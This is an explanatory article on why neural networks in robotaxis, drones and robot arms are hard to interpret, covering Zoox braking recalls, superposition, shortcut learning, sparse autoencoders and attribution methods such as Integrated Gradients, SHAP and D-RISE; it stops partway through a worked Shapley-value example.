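# Black-box and white-box models in autonomous machines: why learned models cannot say which input features they used, and what readable alternatives offer for safety

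## What makes a model in an autonomous machine a black box or a white box?

Robotaxis, driverless trucks, and some drones and excavators are autonomous machines, which sense their surroundings and move through them without a person steering. They depend on models, programs that turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as the label "bicycle" or a steering angle. Engineers used to write most of these programs as explicit rules, but many are now neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure in words, so the reason can be hard to find when the machine does something odd. Such a model is commonly called a black box, and a model whose workings a person can follow is called a white box.

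Engineers usually encounter the problem through an incident. On 24 April 2024, a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was driving itself in Las Vegas with a safety driver aboard. It braked hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Much the same happened in San Francisco four days later. Zoox (2025) wrote that the software had braked "unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist" in the first case. In the second, it had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" as a motorcycle came up quickly from the rear and moved across the lane. The road user who triggered the braking was not ahead of the car in either case. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) eventually counted four collisions to which Zoox cars had contributed, three of them with injuries, in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). Zoox changed the software and recalled 258 vehicles, as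 Claims Journal (2025) reported, though it had told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither fault was a defect. Sudden stops still occur, and Hively (2026) mentions them along with wrong turns and crashes in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), the regulator's letter to Zoox, lists roughly what someone would want in order to find out why such a car braked. For the period starting 30 seconds before each crash, the regulator asks for the video, the measured movements of every road user that influenced the decision to brake, the software's predicted path for each of them, the confidence of those predictions, and the data logs with a key for reading them.

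### From a sensor reading to a turn of the wheel

That request only makes sense for a machine that works in stages, with something to inspect between them, which engineers call a modular design. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes what each part passes to the next, so a reader can trace how information about a single cyclist moves through the system.

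Sensing delivers camera images and a point cloud, the set of points in space where a laser scanner's (lidar's) light was reflected. This data contains only brightness and distance, and does not yet identify a cyclist. Perception turns it into a description of the surroundings. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, a detector gives each object one of twelve classes, among them bicycle, pedestrian, animal and unknown. A tracker then assigns an identity number and estimates the object's velocity. Prediction uses the map and the surroundings to estimate the paths the cyclist may take next and the probability of each. (Autoware treats prediction as part of perception; Kapse treats it as a separate stage.) According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), the forecast in a typical system reaches several seconds ahead. The result is a short description,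 such as "bicycle number 17, two metres to the right, moving at five metres a second, probably going straight on".

The planner chooses the machine's next movement. It receives the predicted objects, the state of the traffic lights and a grid that marks blind spots, and it outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of points with a speed and an acceleration at each. Autoware's *Planning* describes a default setup in which the planner follows written rules and each planning module also publishes a "planning factor", a message that records why the module is stopping, slowing or turning the vehicle.

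The control stage converts the trajectory into a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration. Autoware's *Control* names two standard engineering methods for this, PID control and model predictive control. PID control corrects the vehicle according to how far it has strayed from the target, while model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to choose commands a short way ahead. A person can write out the formulas of both. Automatic emergency braking is also part of this last stage, but it takes its list of objects directly from perception, so a sudden stop may not have come from the planner.

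Because people chose the quantities that pass between the stages, an engineer can compare each one with the video and look for the first that is wrong. Two later Zoox recalls show how far this can narrow down a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes a collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour at speeds over 40 mph, which places the fault in prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a robotaxi that began to move while an e-scooter rider who had just fallen lay on the ground beside it, which would lead an engineer to check perception first. Identifying the stage does not explain the error, however, because an engineer who knows that the prediction was too confident still does not know what in the scene made it so.

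An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor data to movement, without separate stages that hand results to one another. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, took in a 30 by 32 point camera image and an 8 by 32 point laser range image, passed them through 29 intermediate units, and produced a steering direction. Tesla took the same approach at a much larger scale in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced everything from camera input to the vehicle's actuators, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* explains that such a network contains no traffic light detector or lane detector, and any information about lights and lanes is only implicit in its internal numbers. The network also keeps no separate record of each object, such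 as a bicycle.

The term "end-to-end" is used loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system whose training optimises the whole system for the final driving task, even if the system keeps intermediate outputs such as detected objects or a map. Under that definition, engineers can still inspect intermediate outputs in many current end-to-end systems. A modular design doesn't guarantee readable parts either. Many of Autoware's perception modules, such as its lidar object detectors, are already neural networks, and users can replace the rule-based planner with a learned one that sends the same kind of trajectory to control. Engineers can then read the data passed between modules, but not how the learned modules produce it.

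Waymo's robotaxis combine the two designs and use learned models from perception through planning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a learned encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data and outputs named objects along with *embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. A learned decoder turns both into predictions and trajectories, and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories before the car follows them. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the same division.

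In drones and heavy machinery, learned models can control movement more directly. Swift, a University of Zurich racing drone that beat three human champions in 2022, used one network to find the corners of the race gates in the camera image. A second network took the drone's estimated position and speed and computed how hard to thrust and how fast to rotate, doing the work of both planner and controller. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained a network to control digging in simulated soil, then ran it on a 12-tonne excavator, where its output set the speed of the digging arm's joints.

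### What a model can use

An *input feature* is a property of the input that a model can use. A person can check some input features much more fully than others.

Some input features are raw measurements. ALVINN, for example, received 960 brightness values from the blue band of its camera and 256 laser readings. Each value has an exact physical meaning, such as the amount of blue light from a particular direction, but almost no significance on its own. Other features are quantities that engineers chose because they thought they mattered, such as the speed of the car, the gap to the cyclist, or the class "bicycle". These quantities have names and usually units, and anyone with the video and measurements of the scene can dispute their values.

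A *learned feature* is a pattern that a network comes to detect through training, without anyone naming or specifying it. Each layer of a network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and training adjusts all the layers together to improve the final output. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that, in principle, this lets the network arrive at intermediate representations that suit the whole driving task, whereas a hand-built stage suits only its own part. One of a layer's numbers may rise whenever a wheel is in view, and another may rise for a mixture of shadow, road marking and motion that has no name. A learned feature counts as an input feature because the next layer takes it in exactly as the first layer takes in pixels. In Waymo's design, one component also passes such numbers to another, as the embeddings.

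When a network brakes beside a cyclist, the engineer has two hard questions to answer. The first is which input features produced the output. It might have been the cyclist's distance, the crosswalk, or the motorcycle behind. The second is what the learned features stand for. If one internal number rose sharply just before the car braked, it may track cyclists who are about to swerve, or thin upright shapes near white stripes. The two coincide on this street but may not on the next.

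### Black box, white box and secrecy

A model is a *black box* if people can observe its output but cannot tell why it produced that output, even with full access to its inner workings. It is a *white box* if a person can follow and check how it gets from input to output.

A made-up braking rule will serve as an example of a white box. Divide the gap to the object ahead, *d*, by the speed at which the gap is closing, *v*, and brake if the result, the time to collision, is under two seconds:

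*d* / *v* < 2 s

With a gap of 12 metres closing at 8 metres a second, the time is 1.5 seconds and the car brakes. At 5 metres a second, it is 2.4 seconds and the car does not brake. Anyone can see which input features counted and what would have changed the outcome, and anyone who thinks two seconds is too short can object to that threshold. But if *d* comes from a neural network that estimates distance from camera images, the rule is a white box whose input comes from a black box. The labels apply to individual models, and a single machine usually contains both kinds. They also apply to models that do not control the machine, such as those that engineers train to sort failures by cause. Some designs aim for a middle position, with a network that must base its decision on concepts people understand, such as "close to cyclist".

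Both terms have other meanings that cause confusion. In security testing, "white box" often means only that the tester can see the inside of a system, even if they can't understand it. An aircraft's black box is a recorder that helps investigators reconstruct a flight, which makes it nearly the opposite of an unreadable model. Cars carry recorders too, and NHTSA asked Zoox for their data. A machine can have both an excellent recorder and a black-box model. Its log will then contain every input and output, to the millisecond, but not the reasons the model produced those outputs.

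Engineers can still try to explain a black-box model's outputs with a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account that a separate method produces after the model has computed its output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021) presents such methods as the recourse for models that are not interpretable by design, and warns that an explanation that holds for one case may not hold for the model as a whole. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes explaining a black box in this way from building a model that people can interpret in the first place. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what in fact determined the output, and an explanation can be believable without being faithful. For example, "The car braked for the cyclist" is a believable account of a hard stop next to a cyclist, but it is unfaithful if the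 network would have braked just as hard on an empty crosswalk.

In everyday use, "black box" often refers to secrecy as well as complexity. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term both to models too complicated for a person to understand and to models that are merely proprietary. The definition above covers only the complicated ones, because it assumes full access to the model. The philosopher Vincent Müller offers terms for describing the difference. In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), he treats opacity as a relation between a system and a particular person, and asks who cannot obtain the justification for an output and whether they ever could.

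He calls opacity *shallow* when the people affected cannot learn the reasons for a decision but the institution that runs the system could find them out. A motorcyclist who has just hit the back of a robotaxi faces shallow opacity if the company's logs show why the car acted as it did. The law can remedy this by requiring the company to answer questions. NHTSA's letter to Zoox, for example, cites the statute that obliges the company to reply and the fines of up to $27,168 per violation per day if it does not.

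With *standard* opacity, which Müller also calls black box opacity, even the company's own engineers do not know why the network produced its output, and they may not be able to find out through research. Fining the company would not help, because it could disclose everything it has and still be unable to give a reason. For example, if every unit in ALVINN connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 36,600 weights. That is few enough to print in full, but the printout would not show which weights, if any, represent the edge of the road.

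Müller's *deep* opacity concerns data. Nobody can know everything a dataset might reveal once someone combines it with other data or applies a method not yet invented, so nobody can promise that it is anonymous. The street video that a robotaxi fleet stores raises this concern for passers-by. A network's weights are finished and can be inspected, so their opacity is the standard kind.

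## Why can a trained network not name the features it relies on?

Training adjusts a network's weights to bring its outputs closer to a target. For a planner that learns by imitation, the target is the path a human driver took in the same situation. In its simplest form, training looks for the weights *w* that make this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

Σ ‖ *f*(*x*, *w*) − *y* ‖²

Here *x* is the sensor data, *f*(*x*, *w*) is the network's path and *y* is the driver's path. Nothing else enters the sum, so a network that slows down because it has detected a cyclist scores the same as one that slows by the same amount because of the green paint on a cycle lane. Neither network needs to contain a quantity that corresponds to the word "cyclist". A perception network that outputs the label "bicycle" does have one named quantity, because people supplied the label, but its inner layers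 are as unconstrained as the planner's.

The sum also doesn't determine which unit holds which information. Swapping any two of the 29 intermediate units in the road follower ALVINN, together with their connections, doesn't change how the network steers. The same network therefore has 29! possible arrangements, about 8.8 × 10³⁰. The random weights at the start of training determine which one results, so a unit's number doesn't indicate what the unit does.

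### Many units for one thing, many things in one unit

Each unit, or neuron, in a layer holds one number for a given input, called its *activation*. A feature more often corresponds to a pattern across a layer than to a single neuron. In such a pattern, which researchers call a *distributed representation*, activations go up in some neurons and down in others by fixed amounts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Paul Smolensky's work of 1986. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An engineer who switches off one neuron and sees no difference therefore learns little about whether that neuron carried the feature.

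Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that each unit also carries parts of many quantities, because a robot model represents far more quantities than a layer has units. This is called *superposition*. For example, a made-up layer with two units could store three features, with "cyclist" along (1, 0), "crosswalk" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "wet road" along (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these directions are 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, the layer adds their coordinates together.

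| In view | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| cyclist | 1 | 0 |
| crosswalk | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| wet road | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| cyclist, crosswalk | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| cyclist, wet road | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| crosswalk, wet road | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who reads only unit 1 and sees −0.5 cannot tell a crosswalk from a wet road. Reading unit 2 as well distinguishes the two. The state (0, 0), however, occurs both when none of the three features is in view and when all of them are, so neither an engineer nor the next layer can distinguish those cases using this layer's output. If later layers had no other source of information, the car would respond to a cyclist on a wet crosswalk as it would to an empty, dry road.

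Training can still arrive at such a layout, because it works well when features are rare. Suppose the next layer tests for a feature by multiplying the layer's state by that feature's arrow, number by number, adding the results and setting a negative total to zero. With only a crosswalk in view, the test for "crosswalk" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which becomes zero. Any single feature is therefore detected at full strength, and any two together are each detected at half strength. If each feature appears in one frame in a hundred, independently of the others, all three appear together and cancel out in only one frame in a million, which barely affects the average error that training tries to reduce. On real streets they would coincide more often, since cyclists and crosswalks tend to appear at the same junctions. A real layer has thousands of units and can fit in many directions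 that overlap only slightly, so total cancellation should be much rarer than in this example, but a single unit's reading is just as ambiguous.

### Effects that depend on one another

Even if an engineer could read every unit, it would still be unclear how much each feature mattered, because networks do more than add features up. For example, a unit might compute max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 if a cyclist is near and *b* is 1 if the gap is closing. The unit outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, so the cyclist's presence affects the output only when the gap is closing. This is a problem for heat maps and feature scores, which have to give the cyclist's contribution a single number.

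*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested how much *vision-language-action models* rely on their instructions. These networks take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Blanking out the instruction cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98.8% to 12% on one group of simulated tasks, but only from 99.2% to 96% on another. The paper's explanation is that the instruction matters only when the scene alone does not determine the goal. A robot's reliance on its instructions can therefore vary from task to task, even when its weights stay the same.

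### Cues that merely accompany the object

The green paint at the start of this section is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a network learns to use a cue that only accompanies the thing that matters. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains the best-known driving example, in which a network learns to drive from images of both the road and the dashboard. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up when the human driver brakes, and usually both the light and the braking continue for the next few frames. The network can therefore fit the data well by braking whenever the light is on. The hazard on the road caused both the braking and the light, but the light is much easier to detect. When the network drives on its own, the light is off until it brakes, so it is unlikely to start braking.

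Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked out when training data invites this. Call the factors that should determine the movement *u* (the instruction, the object's position) and those that shouldn't *v* (the camera angle, the background). A shortcut becomes available whenever *u* and *v* are not independent in the data. Large robot datasets are pooled collections from many laboratories, each with its own few tasks and camera positions. For two laboratories that share neither, the association between *u* and *v*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

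4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints inside each laboratory, in bits. If each laboratory films one task from one angle, *C* is 0 and the association is 1, so the camera angle gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, *C* is 8 and the association drops to a third. More recordings of the same pairings leave it where it was. Xing and colleagues show three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot episodes, that receive the instruction to put a spoon on a towel and pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the can task came from different parts of the pool.

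Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, deliberately built the fault into a real two-armed ALOHA robot, which had to put a cup on a left or right target depending on a written instruction. In all 100 demonstrations for the left target, the cup was purple and a blue towel lay in the background. In all 100 for the right target, the cup was green and there was no towel. The researchers then ran 20 trials of each combination of scene and instruction. SmolVLA-V1, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded in every trial that kept the training pairings. It failed all 40 trials that crossed them, for example with the purple cup, the towel and the instruction to go right, each time using the arm that matched the colours. The robot would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the training pairings.

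With the cup colour as the only cue, the same model succeeded in 57.5% of crossed trials and took the shortcut in 17.5%. SmolVLA, which builds on a different pretrained vision-language network, was trained on the same cup-and-towel data and took the shortcut in 27.5%. The data makes a shortcut available but doesn't alone determine whether a network uses it. Chance also plays a part, since copies of SmolVLA-V1 trained from different random starts varied widely in a simulated version of the test. The researchers trained only one copy of each model for the real robot.

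Gerigk and colleagues also found a remedy. During training, they added a classifier that tried to guess the task from the image alone, and they adjusted the visual part of the network to defeat it. This kept changing the visual cue, which made the instruction easier to learn from. On the real robot, SmolVLA-V1 then succeeded in all 40 crossed trials. The remedy is less dependable in larger models. In simulation, one of three copies of a model called π0.5 still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. When the researchers examined the simulated networks after training, they could still work out the task from the visual activity alone. The cue was still present, although the network had stopped acting on it. Finding a feature inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

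The evidence for cars is less clean, because researchers cannot control what is beside a real road. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, audited SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner that keeps an internal list of the road users it detects. On 81 frames of real driving, they erased one road user at a time from that list and measured how far the planned path moved. They used a separate formula, based on time to collision, position relative to the car's lane and type of object, to decide which road users could physically matter. On average, the relevant road users had 9.5 times the influence of the irrelevant ones, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant object could shift the plan as much as a real hazard did. Erasing such objects changed the planner's score on the usual accuracy measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the problem.

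"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant according to the formula. A good driver may well slow down for a van parked outside the lane because a child could step out from behind it, but the audit might count that as a fault. Guo and colleagues could check their method against known answers only in artificial scenes where they had planted the shortcuts themselves. In those scenes, the method found the shortcuts with 95% precision and 89% recall.

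### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers tried to interpret neurons one by one and mostly failed, and superposition then became the standard explanation for why neurons are unreadable. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In its study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it.

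In October 2026 the consensus came under attack from one of the people who had helped to create it: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the image network that supplied the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls that a misreading. Cammarata now puts the muddle in that network's last layers down to a poor architecture and weak tools, and reports that a retrained version with ordinary improvements has a last layer in which 99 to 100% of neurons are easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, the estimate is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (The count treats positive and negative activations of a neuron separately.)

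Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The two triggers look unrelated to someone who sees only the end result, but watching the neuron develop shows one idea branching out. Cammarata also expects a network that runs short of neurons to use coarser categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. The two-unit layer above would then have a unit for "something on the road ahead" and would not mix cyclists with wet roads. The essay includes the caveat that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds, especially for weak activations.

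Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs, but only one when judged by its output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally stand for concepts related to it, so a fact distributed across many neurons can still be readable.

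*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that another model, given a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage or on random text. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the network's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the network relies mostly on a small minority of neurons at any moment. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with unrelated functions.

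*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) showed with 23 open models that larger networks need a smaller share of their neurons for each word fragment they process, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest model, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, an engineer could not check an explanation made up of 286,000 labels.

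All these results also come from networks that process text or sort images, where people have words for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The best evidence so far on whether the results carry over to machines that move comes from work with a different tool.

### Splitting activity into readable parts

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It takes a layer's state *x* and turns it into a longer list of numbers, *α*₁ to *α*ₘ, almost all of them zero. Each entry has its own direction *u*ᵢ, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original state by adding up the directions of the few entries that are active. Training minimises

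‖ *x* − *x̂* ‖² + *λ* Σ *α*ᵢ

where *x̂* is the rebuilt state. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction, the second punishes a long explanation, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

For the two-unit layer above, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have three entries, one per arrow. Given (−0.5, 0.87), it would switch on only the crosswalk entry, resolving the ambiguity of unit 1. Given (0, 0), it would switch on nothing, since it can reconstruct that state perfectly with no active entries. But the layer produces (0, 0) both when no features are in view and when all three are, and a sparse autoencoder can't restore a distinction that the layer has lost.

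The entries have no names at first. Ahmed and colleagues, who applied the method to three vision-language-action models, named them by rule. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and named an entry after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the entry was active. The name then had to hold again, with at least 90% precision, in recordings not used to choose it. On the OpenVLA model, a number of entries passed, even on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data, but none of the network's own neurons did.

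This result need not conflict with Cammarata's, because the two tests differ. Cammarata accepts any description that fits a neuron, whereas Ahmed and colleagues accept only concepts from their list. A neuron that responds to shiny curved edges would be readable by Cammarata's standard even though no concept on the list names it. The stricter standard is more useful to someone who wants to know why a robot dropped a bowl. Even by that standard, some movement concepts could be matched to raw units in the two models that have a separate part for generating actions.

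A plausible name for a feature may still be spurious. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the day found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They point out that sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Ahmed and colleagues tested for this with an untrained copy of OpenVLA, which yielded no names.

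They also tested whether the named entries affect how the robot moves, by holding one entry at a high value during movement. For twelve of fourteen movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the entry for one direction high cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The entry was a good predictor of the arm's next movement, but raising it had the opposite effect, so the label alone would have misled anyone who used it to correct the robot.

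When a robot fails, the named entries can separate causes that look identical from outside. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the robot may have misjudged where the bowl was or decided to close too early. When the entry for "gripper closing next" is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues read the failure as an early decision. The entries work well for detecting failures. On π0.5 they caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while a monitor that used the full unlabelled activity caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Diagnosis from the entries is poor so far. On OpenVLA, a language model that turned them into a short report identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to gaps in their list of concepts.

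Sparse autoencoders can also produce reconstructions that look accurate but omit information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders on five robot models. In one version for π0.5, they averaged the activity over the 50 positions at which the model outputs its upcoming movements. The reconstruction captured over 95% of the variation in that averaged activity. When they replaced the original activity with this reconstruction, task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task.

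### What tools can recover

A trained network does not name its features by itself, and neither Cammarata nor the researchers who prefer sparse autoencoders claim that it does. In every case above, people or other models wrote the descriptions after experiments. These tools have made readable much of what seemed hopeless in 2023, so "cannot" is now too strong for single neurons in language models, and probably also for the main states and movements of a robot arm. The evidence for road vehicles is thinner. The audit of SparseDrive could erase road users one by one only because that planner keeps a list of them, and a network that maps pixels straight to steering has no such list.

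Tools have the most trouble with shortcuts. Grant and colleagues describe a robot that reliably put a can of soup into a basket but dropped the can on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres. During training the basket had always stood in the same place, so "basket" and "that spot on the table" applied to exactly the same frames, and an entry that tracked one also tracked the other. Inspecting the entry therefore cannot show which name is right. The same is true of the purple cup and the towel, or of a cyclist and the paint of a cycle lane, if the recordings never show one without the other.

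Someone has to separate features that usually occur together and watch what the machine does. Grant and colleagues did this with a real robot arm. They recorded the network's internal activity while the arm fetched a block, moved the block by 10 to 15 centimetres, and fed the recorded activity back in. In all 50 runs the arm went to the block's old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one lay there and otherwise closed on empty air. The recorded activity came from the part of the network that generates movement, which might be expected to represent places more than objects, so an earlier layer could still represent the block itself. Such experiments give clear answers, but each one tests a suspicion that a person already had, just as Gerigk and colleagues already knew about the towel because they had put it there.

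## Can heat maps and feature scores show afterwards what a network relied on?

An engineer who has only the recording of a hard stop may not yet suspect any particular feature, and a camera image contains millions of pixels. *Attribution* methods offer a place to start. Given a trained network and one input, they compute a score for how much each input feature contributed to the output. For an image, engineers usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay, called a *heat map*. Because the scores concern only the inputs, engineers don't have to untangle the superposed features inside the network first. But the methods calculate their scores in different ways, so what a score measures depends on the method.

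### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest score is the *gradient*, the slope of the output *F* with respect to one input feature:

∂*F* / ∂*x*ᵢ

The slope for feature *i* measures how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. Training already relies on slopes, so software can calculate these with little computation.

The gradient fails to show what a network relied on wherever the output has levelled off. For example, a hypothetical controller might have a hazard level *x* as its only input and brake with strength *x*, up to a maximum of 1, which is full braking. At a hazard level of 2, the car brakes fully, but the gradient is zero because a slightly higher or lower level would not change the braking. The hazard therefore gets a score of 0, although it is the only possible cause of the braking.

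Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to argue for a method they call *Integrated Gradients*. It compares the actual input *x* with a baseline *x*′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image:

score of feature *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The formula averages the slope for feature *i* along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature *i*. In the braking example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The hazard's score is now 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

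The scores from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Even so, the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, any black pixel in the actual image scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network relied on it, so the heat map cannot mark a black tyre.

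Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that meets a list of reasonable requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts this proof and later ones like it, but points out that each fixes the type of method and the path from the baseline in advance.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to models under the name SHAP. The calculation starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. It does this for every possible order and averages the results:

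*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *F*(*S* and *i*) − *F*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out feature *i*. *F*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

A network cannot run with half its inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other examples and averages the outputs. As a shortcut, it usually draws these values as if the features were independent, which can produce an obstacle that the radar places 5 metres away and the camera 80. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations distort the scores because the training data contained nothing like them. Each additional feature also doubles the number of feature groups to evaluate. Ten features form 1,024 groups,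 and for an image the software has to sample the groups or score patches instead of pixels.

Shapley values are complete too, and Lundberg and Lee have their own proof of uniqueness. Each method is the only correct one by its own requirements, yet the two can give different scores. Suppose a car's speed is the lower of two limits, 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the limit of 1, which is the one holding the car back. Shapley values give each limit half, because the speed stays at 0 until both limits are above 0. Sundararajan and colleagues present this example as a mathematical function, without the car, and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

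### Random masking

Object detectors pose a further problem, because their output is a list of boxes with labels and not a single number. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved it with D-RISE, a method that needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. To explain one detection, such as a pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. Draw several thousand random masks. Each is a coarse grid in which every cell is visible with probability *p*, usually one half, and the software then smooths and shifts the grid.
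2. Run the detector on the image behind each mask *M*ᵢ.
3. Find the detection in the masked image that best matches the original one, and record the match as a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1.
4. Add up all the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

The match between the original detection *d* and a new one *d*′ is a product of three numbers:

*s*(*d*, *d*′) = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × confidence that the new box contains an object

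The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. With *w*ᵢ as the highest *s* behind mask *i*, the heat map from *N* masks is

*H* = (1 / *Np*) Σ *w*ᵢ *M*ᵢ

The factor in front, which some versions omit, makes each pixel's score roughly the average match over the masks that left the pixel visible.

Suppose an image has just two patches, a pedestrian's head and legs. The match is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the head, 0.1 with only the legs and 0 with neither. Each patch's score is the average match when that patch is visible, so the head scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the legs score (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, even though adding the legs to the head raises the match by only 0.1. The map correctly ranks the head above the legs, but the scores don't measure how much each patch changes the match.

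Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image for one common detector and 170 for another. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) warns that the results of this kind of masking depend heavily on how many masks are used, what share of cells is left visible and how fine the grid is.

### Two machines with the same scores

Two hypothetical machines each have a radar and a camera. The AND machine brakes only if both sensors detect an obstacle. The OR machine brakes if either one does. When both sensors detect an obstacle, the input is (1, 1) and both machines brake. At the baseline, (0, 0), neither machine brakes.

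A sensor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the sensors can be revealed. In the AND machine, revealing the radar first changes nothing, so the radar contributes 0. Revealing the camera next makes the machine brake, so the camera contributes 1. In the opposite order the camera contributes 0 and the radar 1, so each sensor's Shapley value is 1/2. In the OR machine, whichever sensor is revealed first triggers the braking and contributes 1, and the other contributes 0. Each sensor's value is again 1/2.

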